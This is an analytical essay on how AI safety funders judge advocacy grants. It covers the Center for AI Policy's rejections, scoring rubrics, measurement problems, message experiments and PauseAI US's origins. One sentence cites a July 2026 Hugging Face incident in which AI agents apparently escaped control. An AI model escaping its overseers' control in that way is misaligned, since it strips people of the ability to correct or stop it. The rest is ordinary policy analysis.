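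Averaging penalizes proposals that divide fund managers. If one manager gives a lobbying group +5 and two others give it +1, the average is 2.3 and it fails, while a research project with three scores of +3 passes. Under the S-process, the lobbying group's one supporter could have funded it alone. The Long-Term Future Fund's scores also don't show managers' reasons. A manager who doubts advocacy in general and one who thinks a particular group is badly run might both give +1.

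The fund has published sample portfolios to show what it would support at different budgets. Would-be lobbyists can learn more from these than from the threshold. Most of the 20 or so hypothetical grants are connected to research, and none would pay for direct political advocacy. The closest is a grant for a communications firm that would train people at existing organisations.

Longview Philanthropy has to persuade donors, so it puts more in writing. According to its website in mid-2025, its recommendations include quantitative predictions of the main outcomes and their likelihood. For a campaign, that might be a 30% chance that a named committee votes on a bill within a year. Donors can check such a prediction later, which most funders don't make possible. But Longview has not said whether it also makes predictions for proposals it turns down.

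Manifund still funds projects through public bids and through regrantors, who can approve grants without asking a committee. A protest group loses little by making its case in public, but lobbyists often can't publish the best evidence of their success. The Center for AI Policy would not name the congressional offices that had accepted its suggestions, because doing so would have broken the norms its access depended on.

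### What the Center for AI Policy did with its money

The center's case shows these procedures from the applicant's side in unusual detail because Green-Lowe, its director, published the rejection letters. Most of the evidence comes from him, and some from a former employee. Both wanted funders to spend more on advocacy, and neither could know what the funders said among themselves.

Four volunteers with no political experience launched the center in June 2023. It wanted Congress to require independent audits of the most advanced AI systems, backed by a small government office that could block a release if an audit was unsatisfactory. It drafted a full bill to do this, the Responsible AI Act. It did not ask for a pause. According to Green-Lowe, congressional staff met that idea with blank stares and soon ended the meeting, but they invited the center back when it talked about mandatory audits.

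By May 2025 the center had held 406 meetings with congressional staff. It had also hosted eight briefings, which reached more than 150 staffers, and news outlets had quoted or featured it 46 times. It did this with an average of about six full-time staff. The results are harder to pin down:

- Three congressional offices accepted edits to their draft bills, for example to give a safety office more power or protect its officials' financial independence. None of those bills passed, and outsiders can't check the edits, because the center kept the offices' names secret.
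- The center endorsed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors quoted it in press releases. It was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have spent $5 million on ways for companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers.
- It endorsed Representative Tom Kean Jr. of New Jersey, who later pressed AI companies about their voluntary security promises in a letter that echoed some of the center's own wording.

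Green-Lowe puts the total cost at about $2 million. That is roughly $4,900 per meeting, or $670,000 per accepted edit. Both figures are too high, since the same money also paid for the briefings, the press work and the draft bill. Even exact figures would be hard to use, because there is no benchmark for what an accepted edit to a bill that didn't pass should cost.

The center also had weaknesses. Several people told the former employee that its worst mistake was hiring too quickly, which put people in jobs that didn't suit them and left it short of technical expertise. A restructuring only partly fixed this. Staff disagreed about how best to pursue the mission, and two founding members left early. Green-Lowe had joined as legislative director and had never formally led an organisation, but for much of 2024 he was running the center, writing its model legislation, recruiting its staff and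 applying for its grants.

In 2024 several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. Green-Lowe estimated that he needed about 80 hours to find a new employee but only about one hour to raise that person's pay for a year, so he expanded the center, which reached ten staff in January 2025. Then its income fell by more than half. By May it needed at least $1.6 million a year and had $150,000 left. Its $288,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund would have covered little more than two months at that rate.

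### What the funders told it

| Funder | Response |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | Refused. The center did not clear its "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) groups. |
| Longview Philanthropy | Refused. The center was doing good work, but donors could not fund all the more promising opportunities. |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Refused in March 2024 with a standard letter that blamed the volume of applications for the lack of feedback. |
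| Macroscopic Ventures | Refused after consulting its advisers, without giving a reason. |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Gave $288,000 in 2024. One recommender who did not support the center said that there were too many better US policy groups. |

Open Philanthropy's letter was the most informative. It gave two reasons for the high bar, political sensitivity and unfavourable tax treatment, which together make money for 501(c)(4)s scarce. Open Philanthropy praised the center's policy ideas and said its lobbying record was better than staff had first thought. But it still doubted the center's "political aptitudes" and pointed out that an ordinary charity could do what the center did best, such as developing policy and educating officials.

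The argument is short but coherent. A donor with little money for 501(c)(4)s should spend it on what only those groups can do, which is lobby without limit. Open Philanthropy thought the center was good at policy work but middling at lobbying, so by this reasoning the center was using the scarcest kind of money for work that more plentiful money could have paid for. Green-Lowe was already setting up a partner charity, and a private donor had pledged to support it, but delays at the tax authority held up the gift.

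Green-Lowe objects that the letter contains no scores or benchmarks and covers at most three of the six published criteria. He finds nothing in it about strategic judgement, for example, which seems slightly unfair, because doubts about political aptitude are doubts about judgement. But he is right that he could not have worked out from the letter how far the center had fallen short, or what it would have needed to do to succeed.

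The Long-Term Future Fund's managers were more forthcoming in private. One told Green-Lowe in April 2025 that the center blurred two dangers, unreliable AI in important systems and deceptive AI that kills everyone. The manager feared that the center would stop being honest about extinction to gain influence. Green-Lowe replied with three recent articles in which the center discussed extinction openly. Another manager, who had worked at the center until February 2024, thought political advocacy was unpromising as a whole and did not see the results he was looking for. His time there gave the fund inside knowledge that most grantmakers lack, though someone who has recently left an organisation is not the most neutral judge of it.

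These complaints conflict. Open Philanthropy wanted the center to have better political skills, while one Long-Term Future Fund manager worried that it was becoming too political. If the center had softened its language to please Washington, it might have moved closer to Open Philanthropy's standard and further from the fund manager's.

The refusals were also not fully independent of each other. One recommender at the Survival and Flourishing Fund admitted to "mainly deferring to what DC people told me". Some others who turned the center down in 2025 said third parties had told them it was not a good use of money. Green-Lowe lists eight funders and donors who refused, but a handful of people in Washington may have shaped several of those decisions. Those people may have been right, but if they were wrong, asking more funders would not have corrected the mistake.

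### The case for written scores

Green-Lowe thinks funders should score proposals on a written rubric, a list of criteria with a set number of points for each. Before working in AI policy, he spent five years at HomeBase, which ran yearly grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 counties in the western United States. A rehousing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, 3 for enrolling its clients in health insurance and 2 for raising their incomes. Independent judges marked whatever could not be counted, and HomeBase averaged their marks and published the results.

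He gives several reasons for doing the same in AI safety. Writing down the points forces a funder to decide what it values before it meets a likeable applicant. A grantmaker can still cheat, but only by recording something false, which most people who work for charities would hate to do. Applicants can see what to aim for, or decide not to apply. Outsiders can criticise the criteria. A funder that uses the same scale for everyone also has to explain why a researcher deserves money more than a lobbyist does, which might reveal a bias from the grantmakers' own backgrounds.

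He would let a grantmaker overrule the total as long as they explained why in writing.

Designing and explaining rubrics would cost a large funder little. Open Philanthropy was giving more than $100 million a year to AI governance, and foundations typically spend 11–15% of what they give on administration. Green-Lowe would put a twentieth of that administrative spending into rubrics, or about $550,000 to $750,000 a year, enough for a couple of full-time staff. A medium-sized donor could hire an analyst for three months for about $50,000. A donor with $100,000 to give who did the same would have only $50,000 left for grants, so the analyst's choices would have to do twice as much good per dollar to break even.

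His factual claim, that AI safety funders don't use such rubrics, is well supported. He sent his article to the five largest institutional funders a week before publishing it. Several corrected details, but he says none of the corrections affected his main point. A description published by 80,000 Hours in 2026 matches his claim, and 80,000 Hours has no obvious motive to take his side, since Coefficient is its main funder. Two other applicants reported similar experiences. Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, complained of shallow reviews by Open Philanthropy. Soren Messner-Zidell, an experienced advocate at the Brookings Institution, got no detailed explanation when Open Philanthropy turned down a communications project. They were also disappointed applicants, but they had no stake in the center's quarrel.

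Whether rubrics would lead to better grants is a separate question, and there the evidence is much thinner.

### Would scores invite gaming?

One grantmaker told Green-Lowe that published targets would distort what advocates do. If a funder awarded points for meetings in Congress, groups would arrange hundreds of useless meetings with junior staff. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people are rewarded for doing well on it.

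Green-Lowe replies that a funder can add points for the quality of the meetings and keep adding factors until cheating is more trouble than it's worth. He compares this to restaurant inspections, where a restaurant that sweeps its floors because sweeping is on the checklist does become cleaner.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because clean floors and occupied beds are part of what the inspector and the homelessness funder want. A meeting with a staffer is only a step towards a law, and possibly a useless one. Funders rarely learn which steps helped, so they can't easily tell which points to add to the rubric. For example, the center's 406 meetings are a respectable number for six staff over about two years, but funders can learn almost nothing from that number about whether Congress became more likely to act.

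But some useful criteria are hard to fake. A funder could give points for senior staff who have worked in Congress, for co-sponsors from both parties, or for offices that confirm privately that they used the group's advice. Private confirmation would have let the center prove its three edits without naming anyone publicly.

Funders could also try to measure the final goal directly. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund once suggested to Green-Lowe comparing projects in "micro-dooms", where one micro-doom is a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. A project that lowered the risk by 0.01% would avert 100 micro-dooms. If it cost $2 million, it would avert 50 per million dollars, and a funder could use that figure to compare lobbying with research. The manager has since decided that such estimates are too hard to get right and that grantmakers mostly have to make qualitative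 guesses.

Green-Lowe thinks an honest order-of-magnitude estimate would still help funders. It would if the estimates were that accurate, but if a lobbying group might plausibly avert anywhere from 1 to 1,000 micro-dooms, and a research project from 3 to 300, a funder can't use those estimates to choose between them. He also argues that funders who can't estimate even the order of magnitude should stop picking individual projects and fund every plausible one in the best category, which he takes to be advocacy. That doesn't follow, because a funder that can't estimate the value of single projects probably can't rank whole categories either.

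### Do good funds rely on judgement?

Another Long-Term Future Fund manager rejected the idea outright, saying that no "single functional fund in the world" has formalised criteria. This is wrong. Green-Lowe points to scoring rubrics at several charitable funders, including ones that support rural schools and careers for disabled people. HomeBase used scoring rubrics because federal law required it.

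The manager's better argument was that the fund deliberately employs people with different principles, and a single rubric would make them all apply the same ones. Judgement may also suit advocacy better than a rubric does, as in start-up investing, where the best bets often look odd and most of the rest fail. The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls its approach "hits-based giving". In the worked example, Ana's 10 for the lobbying group would have had no effect on a common scorecard with Ben's and Cal's zeros. Green-Lowe suggests that each grantmaker in funds like these could publish a personal list of priorities, which would preserve the disagreement and still give applicants some guidance.

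A rubric would still require judgement, because somebody has to choose the weights. Suppose a funder gives the center 4 out of 5 for policy drafting, 2 for lobbying and 2 for management. If drafting counts for half and the others for a quarter each, the center scores 3.0. If lobbying counts for half, management for 30% and drafting for 20%, it scores 2.4. The center would meet a bar of 2.8 only under the first set of weights.

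Even so, if Green-Lowe had seen those weights in 2023 and known that Open Philanthropy cared most about lobbying, he could have hired experienced lobbyists before policy writers, or set up an ordinary charity for the policy work from the start. He says he might also have turned the job down because he couldn't achieve what donors expected on the budget they offered. Open Philanthropy could have given him most of this information in a page of priorities with rough weights, without scoring individual proposals.

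### Was the problem the center itself?

The simplest reply to Green-Lowe is that funders judged the center correctly. The former employee at first assumed that funders were broadly opposed to advocacy. He changed his mind after several people who knew the funders blamed the center's own failings, and he now gives its mistakes more weight, though he still thinks the bar for advocacy is too high. He also says that nobody he spoke to thought the center had done more harm than good, and that he knew of no funder that had dismissed it without at least a brief look.

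The success of other advocacy groups partly supports this reply. In the 2024 round that gave the center $288,000, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund got more than five times as much. Both were 501(c)(4)s that lobbied Congress, so evidently neither that legal form nor lobbying was disqualifying in that round. Open Philanthropy, however, said openly that it held 501(c)(4)s to a higher standard, so it might have funded an equally good charity. The letters don't show which of the center's faults mattered most, and Green-Lowe, who had strong reason to look for unfairness, was not well placed to find out.

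A rubric might not have helped the center anyway. Most sensible rubrics for a lobbying group would give points for political experience, and the four volunteers who started the center had none. It got its first large gifts because donors were willing to decide on instinct after a half-hour conversation. That informality made it easy to raise money in 2024, but it also meant the center had no warning when opinion turned against it a year later.

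## Can a funder tell whether advocacy worked?

A funder can usually find out whether an advocacy group did the work it promised, and an experiment can sometimes show that the group's message changes what people think or do. It is much harder to tell whether a law passed because of the group, since ineffective groups are sometimes on the winning side. Even good advocates lose most of their campaigns, so a loss is weak evidence that a group is ineffective.

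### What the money leaves behind

A research grant usually produces work that outsiders can check. For example, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how headlines about AI affect readers. They registered 69 hypotheses in advance and put their data and code in a public archive. A funder who doubted the results could pay a statistician to rerun the analysis, or another team to repeat the experiment.

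A funder has little evidence of whether a lobbying grant worked besides the lobbyists' own account of their meetings. The funder was paying to change legislators' minds, but legislators seldom explain in public why they changed them, and the funder can't observe what they would have done without the lobbying.

Research funders have a version of this problem. A sound paper on controlling AI may change nothing, and if a company adopts the method, somebody else might have published it a few months later anyway. But the funder can at least check that the paper is sound, while someone who pays a lobbyist often can't check either the work or its effect.

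Other kinds of advocacy are easier to inspect. In *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, Abramovitch and Chen (2025) wanted to publish how much good each dollar does in AI safety, as the charity evaluator GiveWell does for global health. They started with YouTube videos because anyone can watch a video and look up its views. They expected technical research to be harder to assess.

### Judging the advocate instead of the result

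In 2011, the political scientist Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, a former foundation official, made the best-known argument against judging advocacy by its results. Their article in Stanford Social Innovation Review compared two American campaigns. Supporters of health care reform had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research, media work, coalitions and grassroots pressure. Supporters of a cap on carbon emissions had made a similar effort, with help from a former vice president, an Oscar-winning film and large companies. Congress passed health care reform in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt thought the difference might be mainly "dumb luck".

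They gave several reasons why luck matters so much. An issue can go nowhere for decades and then move within months, so a campaign that looks dead may be about to succeed. Opponents also learn. Flooding Congress with phone calls once showed that a cause had mass support, but it became nearly useless when everybody did it. No group wins alone, yet many will claim to have been decisive. Academics at Dartmouth College who studied medical costs and organisers with a much broader agenda both helped health care reform, for example.

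Funders often respond by setting interim goals, such as a certain number of co-sponsors for a bill or a first law in one state. Teles and Schmitt warned that reaching these goals can do harm. A small early law may convince politicians that they have dealt with the problem, exhaust the campaign's supporters and alert its opponents. An AI group that won a weak disclosure law would meet its target but might make a stronger law less likely.

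Teles and Schmitt advised funders to support many groups and strategies, accept many failures, and judge the whole portfolio over the longest possible period. They also advised judging the advocates themselves, since a good organisation attracts able people, gathers intelligence and changes tactics that stop working. To find such organisations, grantmakers should read their work, follow the politics closely and ask others in the field whom they trust. Teles and Schmitt admitted that rivals tend to judge each other too harshly and friends too generously, and that all advocates have reason to exaggerate their own importance.

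This advice is sensible but leaves much of the problem unsolved. If results are mostly luck, the insiders who rate an advocate have also been judging from results that were mostly luck. They do see things a funder can't, such as whose drafts legislators' staff use. But a few insiders can all be wrong, as may have happened with the Center for AI Policy. A portfolio doesn't help much either if ten grants go to groups lobbying the same Congress for the same bill, because those grants are likely to succeed or fail together.

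The two returned to the subject in a 2023 interview, Firetail's *A shield not a sword*. Teles described the article as a shield that advocates could use against donors who demanded proof in advance. He compared advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers, where the advocate needs to have a bullet ready but whether it hits depends mostly on the spin. He would want a group to track whatever helps it improve, but worries that this turns into auditing once donors start to look at the same numbers. Schmitt complained that most evaluation only justifies what people already believe, and said funders should investigate things they don't know.

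Professional evaluators thought the article understated what their field could do. In replies published by Stanford Social Innovation Review, David Devlin-Foltz of the Aspen Institute accepted that evaluators can rarely establish exactly who caused a change, but said they can help advocates discover which of their assumptions were wrong. Lisa Ranghelli described studies covering 13 states that examined what groups of organisations had achieved over five years and checked their claims with policymakers, peers and the media. Teles and Schmitt replied that one of the field's planning tools offered a menu of 43 activities, interim outcomes and impacts. They argued that an evaluator who picked from it was still relying on judgement and might as well admit it.

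Devlin-Foltz and Fagen (2012), in *Advocacy Evaluation*, are more specific about what to measure. They ask "so what?" of every number and prefer signs of growing influence, such as how many supporters contact a policymaker at the group's request, or how often policymakers ask the group for advice. They look for evidence that a group contributed to a change rather than proof that it was the cause. Morariu and Brennan (2009), in *Effective Advocacy Evaluation*, reported that only 25% of 211 advocacy organisations had ever evaluated their advocacy.

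The evaluators are right that a funder can measure interim progress, but that progress may not lead to laws. Devlin-Foltz and Fagen themselves listed whether building a group's capacity predicts later policy wins as an open question.

### How much one victory proves

Some simple arithmetic shows how little a funder learns from results alone. Imagine 200 lobbying groups, each working on a different bill. Half of the groups are useless, and their bills have the same 10% chance of passing that they would have had anyway. The other half are good and raise the chance to 15%. On average, 10 useless groups and 15 good ones will see their bills pass. If a funder knows only that a group's bill passed, the chance that the group is good is

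15 / (15 + 10) = 60%

compared with 50% before the vote. A failure tells the funder even less. Of the 175 groups whose bills fail, 85 are good, so the chance falls only to 49%.

A longer record helps only a little. Over 20 campaigns, a good group wins three on average and a useless one wins two. The chance that a group is good is 56% if it has won three and 45% if it has won two. At two serious campaigns a year, a group takes ten years to build that record.

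A funder could instead compare many groups of one kind with many of another, such as groups that hire former congressional staff and groups that don't. If their true success rates were 15% and 10%, the funder would need about 690 campaigns of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. AI safety has far fewer than 1,380 campaigns to compare. A larger difference would take far fewer campaigns to detect, about 20 of each kind if the success rates were 50% and 10%.

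The good groups may still be an excellent investment. If a donor would pay $100 million to see a law pass, raising its chance of passing by five percentage points is worth $5 million to them. A $2 million campaign that does this is a bargain, even though it will probably fail and the donor could never prove that it helped. Unfortunately, a useless group can make the same argument to its donors.

### What funders count instead

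Because laws are rare and credit for them is so uncertain, funders fall back on things they can observe sooner.

| Measure | What it shows | How a group could inflate it |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings held | Access to legislators and their staff | Count short talks with interns |
| Legislators signed up | Willingness to support a statement in public | Make the statement so mild that signing costs nothing |
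| Volunteers | Interest in the cause | Count everyone who ever filled in a form |
| Press mentions | Journalists' attention | Stage stunts, or count reprints and hostile articles |
| Polls | What people answer when somebody asks | Ask a question that few people could disagree with |
| Viewer-minutes | Time spent in front of a video | Buy views, or make longer videos |
| Message experiments | Immediate reactions to a text | Test many messages and publish only the best result |

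Legislators' signatures are among the better measures because anyone can check them. ControlAI's team of three persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly, according to the essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. That is a lot of support for three people to win, but signing a statement is much easier than defying a party leader in a vote.

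The Aspen Institute tried to allow for this in its scorecard for legislators, which Devlin-Foltz and Fagen reproduce. A legislator earns one point for attending an event, two for signing a letter to policymakers and five for pressing influential officials to act. If ControlAI's statement counted as such a letter, a hundred signatories would earn 200 points in total, the same as forty legislators who had each pressed an official. Many campaigners would much rather have the forty. The scorecard is therefore more useful for following one legislator over time than for adding up the scores of many.

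Even a headcount can be unreliable. Organisers counted 300 to 500 people at the London march of February 2026, but Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), written by a media volunteer who took part, describes "thousands". A funder who paid per marcher would owe at least six times as much under the highest figure as under the lowest.

Polls are more rigorous, but they are poor evidence of what any particular advocacy group achieved. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of 1,007 likely voters want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. A lobbyist could use this figure to reassure a nervous legislator. But campaigners can't take credit for it unless they know what voters would have said without the campaign, and it doesn't show how many voters would change their vote over the issue.

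Trends in polls also depend on which questions people compare. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites polls by the Seismic Foundation and others as showing that concern about losing control of AI has held steady at around 60%. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites Seismic for a fall from 67% to 36% in two years. The figures probably come from different questions. A critic could cite the fall as evidence that campaigns had failed badly, while a supporter could cite the steady figure to defend the same campaigns.

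### Minutes of attention per dollar

Abramovitch and Chen made the most ambitious attempt to quantify AI safety communication. They multiplied a video's views by its length and by the share of it that people watched. They weighted the result by the importance of the audience, how well the video conveys its message, and how closely that message matches what the funder wants to say. Then they divided by the cost, including the creator's unpaid time.

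Good channels produced about 150–300 of these quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying people the average world wage of about $6 an hour to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar. A Super Bowl advertisement buys about 8, or 24 after a generous adjustment for its American audience. These comparisons suggest good videos are a cheap way to get attention, even if the estimates are off by a factor of five.

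But the weights can easily decide the ranking. Robert Miles, one of the first people to make videos about AI safety, had about 31.6 million viewer-minutes at an estimated cost of $1 million, or 32 per dollar. An audience weight of 12 raises that to about 380 before the other adjustments. Abramovitch chose a high weight because nearly everyone he asked named Miles first, and three people said they worked in AI safety because of the videos. These are reasonable grounds for thinking Miles's audience matters, but a funder can't tell from them whether the right weight is 3 or 30.

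The raw data were also disputed. One creator objected that Abramovitch and Chen had underestimated the viewing time of his short clips about tenfold and had counted $24,000 of work when he had done only $8,000 worth under his grant. His corrections raised his score from 18 to 389. Abramovitch replied that the cost should be $26,000, since the creator had also worked for weeks without pay. If the creator was right about the viewing time and Abramovitch about the cost, the score would be about 120, more than six times the original.

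The number was soon used in fundraising. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* promoted a programme for twenty new communicators by citing about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar, which it called "remarkable efficiency". But Abramovitch had warned that he was measuring averages, and that funders should care about what the next dollar would buy. Twenty beginners may do much worse than channels that already have an audience.

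More attention also doesn't always mean more action. In 2025 a small YouTube channel, Siliconversations, devoted a whole video to getting viewers to email their representatives. About 80,000 views led to more than 2,000 emails, or about one for every 40 views. A video made with ControlAI got 1.4 million views but apparently led to many fewer emails. A funder who wants legislators to hear from voters would do better to count emails than views.

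### Experiments on messages

Randomised experiments give a funder much better evidence about messages, because chance decides who sees which one. The largest on AI risk are the three that Hoes and Gilardi ran in 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about existential risk, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about a sixteenth of the scale's range.

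The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which people thought were more likely than catastrophe throughout. This is good evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from existing problems.

A longer text seems to do more. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found a substantial shift among 97 Americans who read excerpts from three articles about the dangers of AI. Among the other 718 participants, who read neutral explanations, describing AI in human terms, for example as thinking and making decisions, made little or no difference. Campaigners probably don't need to worry about that choice of words. But the articles may have less effect on ordinary readers, who can stop after the headline, because each participant was paid $16.50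 and had to pass a comprehension test.

A live audience is closer to real campaigning, but the one available study is weak. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people at a Harvard talk Soares gave about his book. Among the 89 who answered both before and after, the average estimated chance of an AI catastrophe rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 who knew only a little about the subject, it rose by 12 percentage points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

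The study had no control group, the audience had chosen to come, and 40 people filled in the first survey but not the second, some perhaps because the talk annoyed them. The result fits the idea that newcomers are easier to persuade, but a funder can't use it to predict how much another lecture would achieve.

Getting people to act is harder than changing their opinions, and the evidence on it is less favorable to groups that lead with extinction. In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on six themes by repeatedly showing 1,063 Americans four of them and asking which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk ranked last. But this method only ranks messages against each other, so even the lowest could still be better than saying nothing. Each theme also had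 only three messages, and one bad message pulled down the average for mental health. Participants only chose between messages, so the study didn't measure whether any message would lead them to act.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a preregistered British trial, reported by the research group Social Change Lab in March 2026, that did ask people to act. The 3,467 adults in the trial read about different harms from AI, and by the end over a quarter had signed a real petition for AI regulation. On an index of willingness to act, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. The environmental text didn't necessarily produce seven times as many signatures as the extinction text, so a funder choosing between messages would want to know what share of readers signed after each one.

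Extinction came last in both studies, which used different methods in different countries, so it is probably a poor opening message for recruiting the general public. This doesn't mean campaigners should drop it, because ControlAI used it successfully with parliamentarians, and people who join because of data centres may not support the laws that an extinction-focused donor wants. The tests also predate the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, which gave campaigners a concrete example of AI agents escaping control.

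Newer tests suggest a way to combine the themes. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups, held in July and August, in which people registered their reactions to messages as they heard them. It found that one sequence worked with men and women on both left and right. The sequence started with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face incident, and ended with future catastrophes. It is promising enough to test properly, but focus groups are small and lack a control group, so these results don't yet justify spending millions on it.

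### Testing on the street and in Congress

Campaigners can also run experiments as part of their normal work. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes how Extinction Rebellion and three researchers randomly varied the wording and pictures of Facebook advertisements for local climate events. The advertisements reached more than 350,000 people in three British cities, none of whom had to sign up for a survey. An AI safety group could test its advertisements the same way and count how many people came to a meeting.

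Protests are harder to randomise, and nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on an AI protest. The nearest evidence comes from animal rights. Rogers, Özden and colleagues studied one group's disruption of the 2023 Grand National, Britain's biggest horse race, using national polls and the group's internal records, and found mixed effects. Timing may explain some of this. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* reports that disruptive protests can damage public attitudes in the short term, but that the Lab's other research suggests the backlash fades. A funder who polled the public the next morning could therefore conclude that a protest had failed, but might conclude otherwise from a poll six months later.

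Testing messages well costs little compared with running the campaigns that would use them. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Nadel (2025) asked for about $52,750 on behalf of Social Change Lab to run experiments in two countries, interview movement leaders and study past campaigns against technologies. Only $13,175 of this was for recruiting participants. With 15 days left to contribute, nobody had offered any money.

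Experiments still need large samples to detect small effects. With 200 people reading each message, an experiment could reliably detect a rise in petition signing from 25% to 38%, but it would probably miss a rise to 30%. Detecting the smaller rise would take about 1,250 people per message.

Experiments on the public can add more participants, but the number of legislators is fixed. Suppose a funder persuaded its lobbyists to visit a random half of the 435 members of the House of Representatives, and then counted how many in each half co-sponsored a bill. If 10% of the unvisited members signed on, the visits would have to raise the rate to nearly 20% before the experiment could reliably detect the effect. Members also talk to each other, so some in the unvisited half would hear the lobbyists' arguments anyway.

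## What changes when a grant pays one person to build a movement?

Paying one person to start a movement is quick and cheap, but it gives that person influence over people who had no part in the grant. Volunteers lend the organiser their time and reputations, but in the early months they usually cannot overrule or replace the organiser. PauseAI US, which grew out of one person's request for a salary, is the best-documented case in AI safety.

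### Holly Elmore's proposal

In July 2023 Holly Elmore asked for $85,000 on Manifund to spend six months organising a popular movement for an AI moratorium. She had just left a research job on wild animal welfare at Rethink Priorities, a think tank. The budget was short:

- $50,000 for salary, including about $10,000 of self-employment tax
- $10,000 for travel
- $10,000 for events, fees and supplies
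- $15,000 as a buffer.

She wanted to find out what worked and did not promise a particular product. Her ideas ranged from an online forum and press articles to demonstrations and stunts, such as suing AI companies for building weapons of mass destruction. Her model was the environmental movement, which has many supporters who are not experts but know enough to vote on the issue and keep its organisations going. AI safety had almost no supporters like that. She thought that the technical problem of alignment was too subtle for a mass movement, but that the public could safely take up "pause until it's safe".

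In a longer comment, also in Manifund (2023), Elmore explained why she was the person to do it. Several people in AI safety had told her they were afraid to do things the AI companies disliked, in case the companies stopped cooperating with them. She argued that in animal welfare, the groups that quietly negotiate for larger cages depend on loud ones such as PETA to pressure companies, and that AI safety had negotiators but no loud groups. She also said she had no attachments in the field to protect. That independence was a large part of what she offered donors, but it also meant that nobody was well placed to restrain her.

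Her track record was respectable but came mostly from other kinds of work. From 2014 to 2020 she had helped run a Harvard student group for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. She listed failures as well as successes, and thought her colleagues would be most grateful for her steadiness and her willingness to do the paperwork. She also had a Harvard doctorate, scientific publications and a popular blog, and she admitted that she knew little about machine learning. A donor could check most of this but couldn't tell from it how she would handle journalists, rival groups and hundreds of volunteers. Hardly anyone could have shown that in 2023, because there had been so few campaigns about AI risk.

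Elmore answered the site's question about possible harm more frankly than many applicants would. She took seriously the danger of a "hardware overhang", in which a moratorium stops companies from using more computing power but algorithms keep improving, so AI advances suddenly when the moratorium ends. She mentioned the worry, which she did not share, that extreme demands hurt moderate ones, and accepted that taking the issue into politics might have "many toxic effects". She did not discuss what would happen if she made a public mistake, fell out with her allies or quit, which in hindsight were the questions a donor most needed to ask.

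She edited the proposal on 7 July so that a charity could fund it, but still worried that it was too political for Manifund. Her only other support then was a one-time gift from Greg Colbourn that covered two months of expenses, and she had started a GoFundMe appeal.

### From a salary to an organisation

PauseAI US registered as a nonprofit corporation in California on 24 January 2024, according to PauseAI's legal page. That was more than six months after the proposal, so the earliest donors were backing a person rather than an organisation.

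By late 2024, PauseAI US had three full-time employees, one of them a lobbyist, and was raising money for the following year. Its Manifund page lists twelve gifts totaling exactly $100,000. One donor gave $90,000 of that, and nine of the other gifts were $1,000 or less. The group wrote that the total covered more than a third of 2025, which implies a yearly budget of under $300,000.

Manifund was PauseAI US's fiscal sponsor until the group got its own 501(c)(3) status and moved its fundraising elsewhere to save on fees. The group later stopped working with Manifund altogether because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, who pleaded guilty to fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

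Larger funders then took an interest. Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026), a notice dated 12 May, records a recommended grant of $200,000 to raise public awareness and build community engagement. That would fund the group for at least eight months at its 2025 rate of spending. The notice names Elmore as the "primary investigator", a scientific term for the person who runs a study. The label fits her role badly, because she was leading people who had not applied for the grant and would mostly never see its terms.

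Backing Elmore in 2023 succeeded as a bet on a founder, because three years later her organisation had staff, charity status and institutional support.

### Who can stop the organiser?

An organiser on a personal grant has to satisfy three groups of people, and none of them can do much about a serious disagreement.

1. The funder controls the money. It can decline to renew the grant, but once it has paid, it can do little except ask for reports.
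2. The volunteers control their own time. They can leave, but they cannot dismiss the organiser, who holds the grant and usually the passwords to the website, the mailing list and the social media accounts.
3. The public, including journalists and officials, judges how the movement behaves. People can condemn it or ignore it, but they have no say in who leads it.

In an established organisation, a board can listen to donors, recruits and policymakers, and can replace the director. An organiser who answers to no board, employer or membership vote decides alone whose complaints matter. This is a particular problem when the three groups disagree. Suppose an angry public attack on an AI researcher brings in $5,000 and thirty recruits, but makes a congressional aide decide never to meet the group. The organiser sees the money and the recruits the same day, but may never learn of the aide's decision.

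*Holly Elmore's Shortform* describes a simpler failure from Elmore's early work. She published a wrong description of a protest and then tried hard to correct it. She had many volunteers but was still "a one woman show" on media work. A critic wanted the effective altruism community to create mechanisms against this kind of unilateral action, which Elmore thought was a silly response to an honest mistake. Her solution was to have her first employee check all communications, because volunteer proofreaders did not know the work well enough to notice such errors. That would catch factual errors, but an employee whose salary depends on the founder is much less likely to stop a message because it is unwise.

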